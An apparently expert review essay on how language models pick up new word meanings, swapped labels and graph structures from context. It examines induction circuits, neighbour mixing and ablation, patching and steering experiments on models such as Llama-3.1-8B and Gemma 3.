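y = y* and y = ỹ

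where y is the model's answer, y* is the true label and ỹ is the label that the swapped examples call for. Take the review "Amazing film!" The true label is positive, and the swapped examples call for negative. No answer can be both. A model that followed the swap perfectly would score zero, and so would a model that ignored it. The zero follows from the definition and tells us nothing about the models.

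A more useful figure is how often the answer matches ỹ. For a task with two labels, this is 100% minus the accuracy that Krishna Kumar reports. On one set of film reviews, some of the models followed the swap this often:

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.5% | 16.6% | 33.6% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% | 21.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% |
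| Gemma-3-1B | 16.0% | 20.8% | 26.5% | 33.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 13.0% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 15.0% | 27.0% | 37.0% |

The examples clearly affect the answers, and their influence was still growing when the experiment stopped at eight examples. Model size doesn't have a consistent effect within this range, since the 4-billion-parameter Gemma followed the swap less often than the 1-billion and 12-billion versions.

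But a figure near 50% could mean that the model has half learned the swap or is guessing. Tasks with three labels help distinguish the two. In one, the model must say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the examples rotate the three labels. After eight examples, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave the true label 53.9% of the time, the rotated label 23.8% and the remaining wrong label 22.3%. The examples had made the model less accurate without teaching it the rotation. On a second dataset for the same task, the figures were 58.9%, 27.0% and 14.1%, which is a weak sign of learning.

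This resembles the early part of the shuffled-days experiment, when the model was giving up the calendar order but had not yet settled on the new one. With more examples, the model might have settled on the labels' new meanings too. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) got a model to follow swapped labels for financial news, though this took substantially more examples than getting a model to adopt a persona.

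Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, gave models with only about a billion parameters up to 32 examples. All of them did better on swapped labels with examples than without, and the improvement generally grew with the number of examples. However, a model that sees no examples and labels everything correctly by the original meanings scores zero on the swapped task, so it could improve a lot just by starting to guess.

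The faulty measure partly explains why the days could be overridden and the labels apparently couldn't, and the small number of examples probably contributes too. The tasks also differ. The shuffled ring has only seven links, so a model that sees enough pairs can repeat one it has already seen, whereas it has to judge each new review before it can swap the label. Model size can't explain the contrast, because both experiments used Llama-3.1-8B.

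Krishna Kumar's prompts also included an instruction to classify each review's sentiment. The swapped examples contradicted this instruction, so a model that kept giving the true label was following it. A model can adopt a swap easily when the instruction and examples agree. In the opposite-day test by Lampinen and colleagues, an instruction and two reversed answers cut the accuracy of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on general yes/no questions from 99.0% to 11.8%. Gemma is larger than any of Krishna Kumar's models, so the comparison isn't exact.

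### Telling a model what a word means

An experimenter can also skip the examples and state the new meaning, as Goworek and Dubossarsky did with "letter" and "mouse". In a further test, they put a single sentence between the instruction and the text to be completed ("The cat chased the tiny gray"), without saying that the sentence and the instruction were connected. Its effect depended on how it related to the instruction:

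| Instruction | Inserted sentence | Relation | Effect on the completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret "letter" as "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | Reinforcing | Almost none |
| Interpret "mouse" as "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | Contradicting | Switches from "mouse" to "letter" |
| Interpret "letter" as "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | Competing | Switches from "letter" to "mouse" |
| Interpret "mouse" as "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | Compatible | "Mouse" becomes less likely, but there is no switch |

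In the reinforcing case, the instruction and the sentence both use "letter" for the animal. In the contradicting case, the instruction makes "mouse" a word for something you post, but the sentence uses "letter" for something that eats crumbs, which suggests the opposite redefinition. In the competing case, the sentence uses "mouse" for the animal just after the instruction has given the animal another name. In the compatible case, the sentence also uses "mouse" for the animal, but the instruction has only given "mouse" a new meaning, so the word could have both meanings, as "bank" does.

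Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the model treats the instruction as evidence about the word's meaning, open to revision by later usage. Similarly, if someone announced a new meaning for a word and immediately used the word in the old way, you might wonder whether they had changed their mind.

A simpler explanation is that the model may have been repeating a recent word, as models tend to do. In both cases where the completion switched, it switched to the word in the inserted sentence. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the same sentences had little effect without an instruction. "The letter eats crumbs" on its own didn't lead the model to write that the cat chased a letter. But the instruction may have made both words plausible completions, so that one more mention of a word was enough to make the model choose it.

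The compatible case is also less robust than the two reversals. Goworek and Dubossarsky reworded the instruction on 56 of the pairs to apply "for the rest of this conversation". The contradicting sentence still raised the probability of the word it contained by about 50 percentage points, but the compatible sentence now made "mouse" slightly more likely instead of less.

### Stronger models and stubborn associations

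Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, tested redefinitions on nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They gave new meanings to 150 Mandarin nouns and asked the models to translate sentences containing them into English. One prompt redefines the word for "programmer" as "apple". The sentence to translate might be about ripeness, which suits the new meaning, or employment, which suits the old one.

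With reasoning switched off, the models used the new meaning in 75% of their answers and the old one in 19%. They used the new meaning 64% of the time even when the sentence suited the old one. They were a little less likely to adopt a new meaning for a common word (71%) than for a rare one (79%), as we would expect if common words have stronger associations. In each of four open model families, the larger model adopted the new meanings more often. The rates ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 98% for Gemma-3-27B.

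A high rate of using the new meaning isn't always good, though. One version of the prompt told the models to ignore any newly created rule, and they still used the new meaning in 60% of their answers. GPT-5.5 did so 29% of the time. With reasoning switched on, that fell to 0%, while its rate under the other four versions of the prompt was above 99%. Reasoning had the opposite effect on two Qwen3 models, which then used the new meaning almost every time, even when told not to.

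GPT-5.5's results are the best evidence here of reliable, selective override in behaviour, but they don't show how much of the word's role has changed. A translator can substitute "apple" for the redefined noun without drawing any conclusions about apples, and Wu and colleagues didn't examine the models' activations.

An old association can also affect a model that answers correctly. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this with a test inspired by the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word for a different colour. The prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The correct answer under the new meaning is "forest", but the old meaning suggests "hospital". In a control prompt, "class" replaces "doctor", so nothing suggests "hospital".

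The measure is the logarithm of how many times as probable "forest" is as "hospital". For one small Gemma model, it was about 16.8 in the control prompt and 8.0 in the prompt with "doctor", so "forest" was about 19 million times as probable as "hospital" in the first and about 3,000 times as probable in the second. The model would almost always choose "forest" over "hospital" in both prompts, so a test based only on which word it preferred would miss the difference.

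Wang found this pull, on average, in all 11 open models tested, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters. It was weaker in larger models. It was also stronger for words with a stronger old association, except when the prompt redefined a word as its opposite, such as "small" as "big".

Wang used those opposites in a further experiment on five of the smaller models, copying activations from the control prompt into the prompt with the familiar word at three positions: the word being defined, the new meaning in the definition and the later mention of the word. This restored nearly all of the new meaning's lost advantage. Wang then took the activation for the new meaning from a different pair of words. The old association still weakened, but the new meaning lost much more support, so the advantage was not restored.

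The model therefore has to retain the new meaning as well as suppress the old association. It is less clear exactly what the model has to retain, because the activation from the other pair usually came from a different word. That activation may have failed because it carried the wrong word, not because it lacked a link between the right word and its new definition.

### Change over a conversation

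Outside experiments, people seldom announce that a word has a new meaning. A conversation is more likely to gradually change how a model treats a topic. When Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma 3 the scripted conversation about a chatbot's consciousness, the model's answers changed as well as its representations. Its accuracy on questions about consciousness fell from 86.4% to 36.4%. After a conversation in which a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god, accuracy on questions about that topic fell from 77.8% to zero. Accuracy on general factual questions was still 95.0% after either conversation.

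The change is selective, as a change of meaning would be, but it looks more like a change in what the model presents as true. A model that starts answering "Yes" to "Do you experience qualia?" may be using "qualia" in the same sense as before. Showing that the word's role had changed more widely would require testing which other inferences the model now draws from it.

The representations also depended on the part the model was playing. In a scripted argument between two chatbots, one of which claimed to be conscious while the other denied it, the representations flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had a much weaker effect than the conversations, even when they were about a language model that becomes conscious. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 than in the largest one, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little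 change.

The conversations had not erased the earlier arrangement of the representations either. Lampinen and colleagues added one more exchange to the end of the chakra conversation, in which the user asks for a review of the earlier answers and the chatbot criticises them. This moved the representations part of the way back.

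## What produces the map-like geometry?

Park and colleagues think Llama-3.1-8B infers the graph from the walk, reorganizes its representations to match, and can then predict the next word. Andy Arditi offered a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a blog-track post for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. On Arditi's account, the model predicts the next word by recalling pairs of words from earlier in the walk, and the map is a side effect of how it recalls them.

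### Recalling pairs of words

The explanation relies on induction circuits, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, linked to the way language models predict later tokens better than earlier ones. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Suppose a walk contains "apple bird" and later returns to "apple":

1. At "bird", a previous-token head gives most of its weight to the position just before, and adds information about "apple" to the activation for "bird". That activation now includes a record of which word came before.
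2. At the later "apple", an induction head in a higher layer gives most of its weight to positions whose record matches the current word. One of these is "bird", and the head copies "bird" towards the output.

Any word that came straight after "apple" in the walk is one of its neighbours, so the recalled word is always a valid prediction. If "house" has also followed "apple", the circuit can divide the probability between the two words. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes small models that learn to do this accurately, using heads that compute next-token probabilities from the word pairs in the context.

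*What Survives the Reset* (2026) points out that no part of the circuit depends on what the tokens mean. It would work just as well if "apple" and "bird" were meaningless strings. So if induction circuits explain the predictions, the model can follow the walk without giving "apple" a new meaning or discarding its old one.

### Removing the heads

To test this, Arditi first had to find the relevant heads. He gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of 32 random tokens, each sequence repeated once. In the second half of such a sequence, an induction head gives its weight to the token that followed the current token the first time round, while a previous-token head always gives its weight to the token just before. Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads on both patterns, set the output of the top-ranked heads to zero, and had the model continue walks on the sixteen-word grid:

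| Heads removed | Approximate valid-neighbour probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads from outside both top-32 lists | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

In a separate replication, jackransome also removed the top 32 previous-token heads, and the model then scored 0.28. Guessing evenly among the sixteen words would score 0.19, so removing about 3% of the model's heads eliminates most of its ability to follow the walk.

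Without the top induction heads, the model predicts less well but still improves as the walk gets longer, whereas without the top previous-token heads it stops improving. A likely reason is that every induction head depends on information from previous-token heads, so removing the previous-token heads also disables the lower-ranked induction heads that could have taken over.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports some support for this dependence in three other models. Removing eight or nine previous-token heads cut accuracy at completing repeated patterns from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B, from 1.00% to zero in OLMo 1B and from 4.80% to 0.30% in OLMoE. But the models were rarely right even with all their heads intact, and removing the same number of random heads from OLMoE also cut its accuracy, to 1.30%.

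The abstract of Arditi's post describes the model's performance as "fully explained by induction circuits", which is a stronger claim than the ablations justify. They show that good predictions depend on the heads in these circuits, but they don't rule out other contributions. With the top 32 induction heads ablated, the model still scores twice chance, and either lower-ranked induction heads or some other process could be responsible. Setting a head's output to zero can also disrupt later layers, which never received such an input in training. Ablating random heads only partly controls for this, because previous-token heads may be more important than most heads in all kinds of text.

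Removing the top 32 induction heads left the class-mean vectors in a recognizable grid, although the predictions were poor. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads made the grid disappear. The grid therefore seems to come from the previous-token heads, although Arditi judged this by looking at the plots, not by using a measure such as Dirichlet energy.

### How mixing draws a map

A model can predict neighbours almost perfectly without having a map-like geometry. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) trained small models from scratch to name a word's successor on a graph of 60 nodes, and all of them were right more than 99.9% of the time. The correlation between distances in the model and distances on the graph was 0.04 for a chain and 0.63 for a network with some random long-range links. These models stored the graph in their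 weights instead of picking it up from a prompt, but the result suggests that accurate prediction alone doesn't explain the map in Llama.

Arditi's explanation is neighbour mixing. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to the current one, and in a walk the preceding word is always a graph neighbour. "Bird" comes after "apple" on some occasions and after "car" or "milk" on others. The class-mean vector averages over these occasions, so it contains "bird" plus roughly the average of its neighbours:

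new vector of a word = its old vector + the average of its neighbours' old vectors

A ring of six words shows what this does. Put "apple", "bird", "car", "egg", "house" and "milk" in a circle, in that order, and give each a vector with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. The squared distance between any two words is then 2, so nothing in the vectors reflects the ring. After one round of mixing, "apple" and "bird" become:

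- apple: (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5)
- bird: (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0)

These differ by 0.5 in four places, so the squared distance between them is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

| Steps apart on the ring | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

Distances in the vectors now increase with distances on the ring, although no step of the calculation involved finding the ring's overall shape.

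To see why, it helps to break the arrangement down into patterns, as with the four-word chain earlier. Here are three patterns on the ring and what one round of mixing does to them:

| Pattern | apple | bird | car | egg | house | milk | Effect of mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Multiplied by 1.5 |
| Middle | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Multiplied by 0.5 |
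| Fast | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | Erased |

In the fast pattern, "apple" has the value 1 and both its neighbours have −1, so adding their average gives 0. In the slow pattern, "apple" also has the value 1, but both its neighbours have 0.5, so the same step gives 1.5. A second slow pattern is at right angles to the first, and plotting the words by their values in the two patterns arranges the ring as a regular hexagon. This pair accounts for 40% of the variation among the words before mixing and 90% after one round, so principal component analysis will pick it out.

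Arditi did the same with the sixteen-word grid, starting from random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the size of Llama's activations. Random vectors that long are all about equally far apart, as in the ring example. A plot of the original vectors showed no structure, but a clear grid appeared after one round of mixing.

This proves that neighbour mixing can produce the map-like geometry, but not that it does so in Llama. To test that, Arditi looked at the individual activations for the last 200 words of a walk instead of averaging them. As neighbour mixing predicts, activations for the same word formed separate clusters depending on the preceding word, and each cluster tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

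In his replication, jackransome compared the two-dimensional planes in which the map appeared across ten repeats of the experiment. When the same words stayed in the same places, the planes were very similar. When he kept the words but shuffled their places, the planes were barely aligned, which he hadn't expected. He concluded that neighbour mixing explains this, because under mixing a word's position depends on its neighbours.

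I think this result counts against the model having a reusable map. If the model had general-purpose directions for "row" and "column" and placed words along them, the plane would stay the same wherever the words went. But any process that built the map out of the words' own vectors would give a different plane for each placement, whether or not previous-token heads were responsible.

### What the simple account leaves out

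Arditi acknowledges several gaps. One is that a real attention head multiplies the previous word's vector by a low-rank matrix before adding it, rather than adding it unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, this matrix can preserve at most 128 independent directions out of 4,096.

The map's shape could depend heavily on whether the head writes its information about neighbours in directions that overlap with those of the words' own vectors. If the directions were completely separate, the squared distances on the six-word ring would be 3, 2.5 and 3 for words one, two and three steps apart. The closest words would be those that share a neighbour, and the first principal component would split the words into two alternating groups, so the map wouldn't look like a ring. In Llama, the clusters that lie between two words suggest that the copied information does overlap with the words' own directions, but we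 can't tell from the toy model how much.

The timing is also puzzling, because previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt but the grid becomes clear only after many words. Some delay is inevitable, since a word's average can't reflect a neighbour until that neighbour has come before it. But even a corner word appears about eight times in a window of 200 words, which is nearly always enough for both its neighbours to have come before it, so something else must improve as the walk gets longer.

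The account covers only one task, in which recalling pairs is enough to do well. Models also learn from context in other ways. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* cites a finding by Yin and Steinhardt that when a model learns a task from a few examples, its performance depends mainly on function-vector heads, which pass on a representation of the task. Many of these heads behave like induction heads early in training and change later. So an explanation of graph tracing may not apply to a prompt that redefines a word or swaps two labels.

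### Averaging over the context and across layers

Arditi notes that Yang and colleagues' 2025 theory could explain the timing. Yang and colleagues call the process double convergence because representations stabilize both as the context gets longer and from one layer to the next.

Yang and colleagues prove their results for a simplified language model in which each layer has a single attention head, followed by a transformation of each position separately. They assume that each layer's attention is a mixture of four kinds: attention to the same word, to its neighbours on the graph, to all words, and to the first token of the prompt. They also assume that a head that attends to a set of words spreads its weight over them roughly in proportion to how often they have occurred. The theory doesn't explain where the attention weights come from.

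Under these assumptions, the vectors for different occurrences of a word become more alike within each layer as the prompt gets longer. The maximum difference between the word's vector at position k and a fixed vector for that word shrinks roughly as 1/√k, so making the context four times as long about halves it. Early in a walk, the heads average over a small and uneven sample of neighbours. Later, the sample is large enough for the pattern to show. This would explain why the map sharpens gradually even though the same heads are active throughout.

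The fixed vectors then change from layer to layer. Before the separate transformation of each position, the rule is

z′(x) = a · z(x) + b · (average of z over the neighbours of x) + c

Here z(x) is the fixed vector for word x, and a and b are the shares of attention to the same word and to its neighbours. The last term, c, comes from attention to all words and to the first token. It is the same for every word, so it shifts the whole map without changing its shape. If we leave out c and set a and b to 1, the rule matches Arditi's neighbour mixing, except that neighbours the walk visits more often get more weight.

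Each layer repeats the averaging. On the six-word ring, the effect builds up quickly:

| Rounds of mixing | Size of slow pattern | Size of middle pattern | Variation due to slow patterns | Energy relative to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 2.40 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 90% | 1.20 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 99% | 1.02 |

The last column is the Dirichlet energy divided by the sum of the words' squared distances from their average. This ratio falls towards 1 rather than 0 because the slow patterns remain. Yang and colleagues explain the leftover energy in Llama the same way.

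Real models also carry each word's vector forward from layer to layer through the residual stream. Yang and colleagues leave this out of the main proof, but they show that including it adds 1 to the weight a, which slows the process but doesn't stop it. In the ring example, when a rises from 1 to 2, the slow pattern grows relative to the middle one by a factor of 1.67 per round instead of 3.

### How an old meaning could fade

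The theory also suggests how context might suppress a word's pretrained meaning. Suppose three fruits and three tools alternate around the ring: apple, hammer, pear, saw, plum, drill. If one direction in the embeddings separates fruit (+1) from tools (−1), the words' values along it form the fast pattern, and one round of mixing erases them. The model could then lose the distinction between fruit and tools without a process that identifies and removes the old meaning.

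But if the three fruits sit side by side, with the tools on the other half of the ring, the distinction survives. The middle fruit goes from 1 to 2, and the fruits at either end stay at 1. Averaging therefore removes only the pretrained differences between linked words and preserves the pretrained meaning they share.

The shuffled days of the week are a harder case, because the old calendar circle remained in the first two principal components. On a ring where each day links to the day two after it, one round of mixing multiplies the new circle's width by 1.62 and the calendar circle's by 0.78. If the calendar circle starts three times as wide as the new one, it will still be wider after one round but not after two. The theorem describes what happens as the number of layers grows without limit, so it doesn't predict which circle will be wider at layer 21 of a 32-layer model. The calendar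 circle's presence there is compatible with the theory, but it shows that the old arrangement can remain after a good deal of mixing.

### How well does the theory fit a real model?

In real models, just over 70% of attention fits the theory's assumptions, meaning that it goes to the same word, a graph neighbour or the first token. This isn't just chance, because on the sixteen-word grid, attention spread evenly over the walk would put only about a quarter of its weight on the same word or its neighbours. However, the 70% figure includes attention to the first token, which does nothing to shape the map. It also doesn't measure whether attention is spread over neighbours in the proportions the proof requires.

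The theory predicts that occasional jumps to a random word should hardly affect the map, and Yang and colleagues designed their noisy walk, which includes such jumps, to test this. The prediction follows because, on average, the jumps link every word weakly to every other, and averaging over all the words adds the same vector to each.

Llama learned to ignore the jumps, but this is weak evidence for the theory, since a model that just copied pairs, favouring frequent ones, would ignore them too. Yang and colleagues also counted errors in the model's predictions, whereas the theorem is about its representations and doesn't cover how the model turns those into predictions.

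### Rivals or versions of the same account?

The theory mostly generalizes Arditi's account. Both explain the map as a result of averaging neighbours, and neither requires the model to search for a low-energy arrangement. Yang and colleagues describe the attention they assume as a broader version of what induction heads do. An induction head at "apple" draws information from "bird" or "house", so it also mixes neighbours.

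But previous-token heads, which Arditi considers the main source of the map, don't strictly satisfy the theory's assumptions. At each occurrence of "bird", a previous-token head puts its weight on one neighbour instead of spreading it over all of them. The vectors for "bird" therefore form a cluster for each preceding word, as Arditi found near the end of a 1,400-word walk, and never settle on one point however long the walk is. Only their average over many occurrences behaves as the theory describes.

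The two accounts also predict slightly different maps. The neighbours of "bird" on the grid are "apple", "car" and "milk", which the walk visits in the ratio 2:3:4. If previous-token heads do the mixing, each neighbour should make up a third of what those heads add to "bird", because a random walk is equally likely to arrive from any of them. On Yang and colleagues' theory, the shares should follow the visit ratio, at 22%, 33% and 44%. Measuring the shares would help show which heads do most of the mixing.

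The map survived ablation of the top induction heads, which favours previous-token heads as the main source of the mixing. This evidence is inconclusive, because removing previous-token heads also disables the induction heads that depend on them. However, the energy in Llama's slowest patterns rises from layer to layer while total energy falls, which suggests repeated averaging rather than a single round. Most plausibly, previous-token heads supply much of the mixing and later layers build on it.

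Kowalyshyn and colleagues raise an objection that would apply to both accounts. When they mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring of the same words, Llama's activations showed both shapes, in separate directions. They argue that a circuit that only accumulated word pairs would produce a single blend of the two graphs.

Averaging over a blend can preserve both shapes, so this doesn't follow. For example, a prompt might alternate between the calendar ring and a ring that links each day to the day two after it, so that each word's neighbours come equally from both rings. If the vectors for the seven days start out equally far apart, one round of mixing multiplies the calendar circle by 1.20, the other circle by 0.86 and everything else by 0.44. The calendar circle appears in the first two principal components and the other circle in the next two, at right angles to the first, although the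 calculation never separated the two rings.

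## Does the model use the geometry, or only copy word pairs it has seen?

Even if the map in Llama-3.1-8B's activations comes from neighbour mixing, the model might still use it to predict the next word. The map might also be a by-product that researchers can detect in the activations but that has no effect on the model's predictions. Arditi regards it as a by-product, whereas Park and colleagues think the predictions depend on it.

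The obvious test is to change the map and see whether the predictions change, but the result is hard to interpret because copying word pairs also requires some of the information in the map's directions. These directions help to distinguish words, and copying depends on recognising the current word. They probably also hold part of the record that "apple" came just before "bird", which induction heads use when "apple" comes up again. Damaging these directions should therefore harm the predictions even if no part of the model uses the grid as a whole.

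### Moving a word to a new position

Park and colleagues took the activation of the last word in a prompt and changed its coordinates on the first two principal components to another word's average coordinates. They left the rest of the activation alone. If the walk had reached "apple" and they gave it the coordinates of "sun", a model that relied on those coordinates would predict a neighbour of "sun". They used 1,000 random contexts and moved the last word to every other position in each. This is how often the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the new position:

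| Change to the last word's activation | Ring | Grid | Honeycomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two components moved | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| Three components moved | 77% | 68% | 42% |
| No change | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |

The rates without a change are above zero partly because nearby positions share neighbours. For example, "apple" and "milk" are both next to "bird" and "house".

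Park and colleagues call the method "rather rudimentary" and conclude that the components have some causal role in the model's output but don't fully explain it.

A model that only copies word pairs would also respond to this intervention. Giving "apple" the coordinates of "sun" makes its whole activation more like that of "sun", so an induction circuit may retrieve words that followed "sun". The benefit of a third coordinate fits this explanation. Two coordinates specify any position on a ring, so a model that used those positions would have little need for a third. Yet adding one raised the success rate on the ring by 16 percentage points, perhaps because it made the activation still more like the target word's.

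In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved the words' activations more carefully, using a five-by-five grid and a cylinder. They fitted a smooth, curved surface through the average activations for the positions on each graph. Then they replaced the activation at the end of a walk with successive points along a path between two of these averages. When the path followed the surface, the predictions shifted gradually from one grid position to the next, and moving along one side of the grid hardly affected the position along the other. When the path was a straight line, the predictions jumped between distant positions.

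This is good evidence that following the surface controls the model better than following a straight line, but weaker evidence that the model uses the grid. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the surface using each word's place on the graph, so a path across it passes near the average activations for the words in between. As the activation came to resemble the average for each word, a model that only copied word pairs would predict the words that had followed that word. A curve through the same averages in alphabetical order would probably make the predictions change in alphabetical order.

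### Deleting the map

Another approach is to delete the map's directions from the model's activations. jackransome ran the experiment ten times with the same words in the same places on the grid, so that the map would appear in similar directions each time. He took the first two principal components from these runs and found three directions that captured 93.3% of the variation among the components. Deleting these three directions reduced the valid-neighbour probability from 89.4% to 69.5%, averaged over ten prompts of 1,500 tokens. Deleting three random directions left it at 89.7%.

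A loss of 20 percentage points is large for deleting three directions out of 4,096, but random directions are a weak control. Principal component analysis selects the directions along which the words differ most, whereas three random directions would on average contain less than 0.1% of the variation. A fairer control would delete three directions that distinguish the words equally well without arranging them in a grid. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* applies this kind of deletion to a different task and partly addresses the weakness by making the random change to each word's activation as large as the change that removes the graph.

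jackransome also combined the deletion with the removal of what he calls copy heads. His results for these heads closely match Arditi's for previous-token heads:

| Removed | Valid-neighbour probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% |
| Three map directions | 69.5% |
| Top 32 copy heads | 28% |
| Top 32 copy heads and three map directions | 20% |

Choosing evenly among the sixteen words would give 18.8%. In another test, removing both the top two copy heads and the map directions did more damage than removing either alone. He infers that other parts of the model help build the map, that the two heads also contribute in some other way, and that the map is an important part of how copy heads work.

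With 32 heads removed, deleting the grid's directions still lowered the model's score by another 8 points. If these are the previous-token heads, removing them should already have destroyed the grid, as it did in Arditi's experiment, leaving little or no grid to delete. The directions may instead matter because they help to identify words, whether or not those words form a grid.

jackransome's post also misdescribes the evidence it sets out to reconcile. It says that removing induction heads destroyed both the performance and the geometry, but in Arditi's experiment the grid survived. The difference matters because that model predicted poorly despite its grid, so the map alone is evidently not enough for good predictions. It could still be useful to the intact model, however, if induction heads are the part that reads it.

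### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn and colleagues count their mixed walks on a grid and a ring as evidence against pure copying, because each graph appeared in its own subspace (set of directions). But averaging over both sets of neighbours could preserve both shapes, as with the two rings of weekdays.

Suppose all sixteen words start at a squared distance of 2 from one another, and each word's vector then gains half the average of its grid neighbours and half the average of its ring neighbours. For two words from the middle of the grid that have no neighbours in common, the squared distance becomes:

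- 1.4 if they are linked only on the ring
- 1.9 if they are linked only on the grid
- 2.4 if they are not linked

Links on both graphs bring words closer together, although the calculation doesn't identify either graph. How clearly the two shapes would appear on a map depends on how the words are arranged.

The evidence for separate subspaces is also weaker than the description suggests. The published plots show the grid's links and the ring's links over the same points in the same two dimensions. Kowalyshyn and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how the subspaces align with each graph.

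Their energy measurements raise another doubt. On the ring alone, the normalised energy did not fall as the context grew, and it was surprisingly high, at about 0.8. Sixteen unrelated vectors would score about 1.07 and a perfect circle 0.08, so Llama's representations are much closer to unrelated vectors, even though the map shows a ring.

Weak neighbour mixing could explain this. If each word starts with an unrelated vector and adds a quarter of its neighbours' average, the energy is 0.84. The two slow patterns that produce the ring are then the largest, so they form the first two principal components, but they account for only 20% of the variation. The map can therefore show a ring even when most of the differences between the words are unrelated to it.

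### Does the model prefer simpler graphs?

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also looked for signs of inference in how quickly the model learned each graph. They fitted its accuracy after N words with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = p₀ + (q − p₀) · σ(b + γN^(1−α))

Here p₀ is the accuracy early in the prompt, q is the accuracy the model eventually reaches, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The numbers γ and α describe how quickly evidence builds up. The initial bias b is usually negative, and a more negative value means the model needs more evidence before its accuracy rises.

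They then assumed that the bias depends on the graph's complexity C:

b = b₀ − λC

They measured C as the number of bits needed to list the graph's links, at four bits per link. C is 96 for the grid, which has 24 links, and 64 for the ring, which has 16. The fitted λ was positive, which they interpreted as a penalty on complex graphs. They expected copying to give a λ of about zero, because induction heads accumulate word pairs in the same way whatever the graph.

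Two graphs aren't enough to establish a penalty on complexity. By the second formula, the bias for the ring minus the bias for the grid equals 32λ. So λ is just that difference divided by 32, and anything that gives the grid a lower bias than the ring will make λ positive.

Copying could easily be slower on the grid than on the ring. Counting each direction separately, the grid has 48 word pairs and the ring has 32, so a given pair comes up about once in 48 steps on the grid and once in 32 on the ring. If a copying circuit had to see each pair several times, it would need about 1.5 times as much context for the grid. The grid's complexity is also 1.5 times the ring's, because both ratios are based on the number of links. The circuit would therefore appear to penalise complexity even if it didn't represent either graph as a whole.

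They also found that the model took longer to learn the grid when more of the prompt came from the ring. Copying could explain this too, because such a prompt contains fewer pairs from the grid to copy.

### Transplanting and steering activations

These comparisons don't test whether the model uses what its activations encode, so Kowalyshyn and colleagues also intervened on the activations directly. They made 200 pairs of prompts, each consisting of a grid walk and a ring walk that ended at the same word. Then they copied the last word's activation from one run of the model into the other, a technique called activation patching. They measured how far this moved the model's preference between the two graphs' neighbours. A score of 0 means no movement, and 1 means that the patched run fully adopted the other run's preference:

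| Layer | Preference transferred |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.60 |
| 26 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 0.99 |

The high scores in late layers are almost inevitable. The model computes its prediction from the last word's activation in the final layer, and after layer 30 only one layer remains. Copying the last word's activation this late therefore carries over the first run's prediction, however that run arrived at it.

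The result at layer 16 is more informative because the patched run still has many layers in which attention heads can retrieve information from its own walk. By the middle of the network, the last word's activation must contain much of what determines the preferred graph. But the activation could include words that induction heads had already retrieved.

To check whether the model was only copying word pairs, Kowalyshyn and colleagues tested links that never appeared in the prompt receiving the activation. In late layers, patching still favoured the words at the other end of these links. However, the activation came from another prompt, where the model could have seen the same links many times and copied them. A 1,400-word walk on the grid crosses each link about 29 times in each direction. A real test would have used links missing from both prompts.

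The other intervention, steering, adds the same vector to activations in many prompts. They subtracted the average activation at the end of ring walks from the average at the end of grid walks, using 1,000 walks of each kind. They then added multiples of the difference to activations in new ring prompts:

| Vector added | Share of the grid–ring contrast recovered |
|---|---|
| Difference at its natural size | 0.087 |
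| Difference at five times its natural size | 0.449 |
| Random vector of the same length as the five-times difference | 0.019 |
| Five times a difference computed from shuffled labels | −0.006 |

Subtracting the vector moved the predictions the other way. The controls show that the effect depends on the vector's direction, not just its size. One vector works across many prompts, so this is better evidence than late patching provides that the model has a general signal for which graph it is following. But the effect is small at the vector's natural size.

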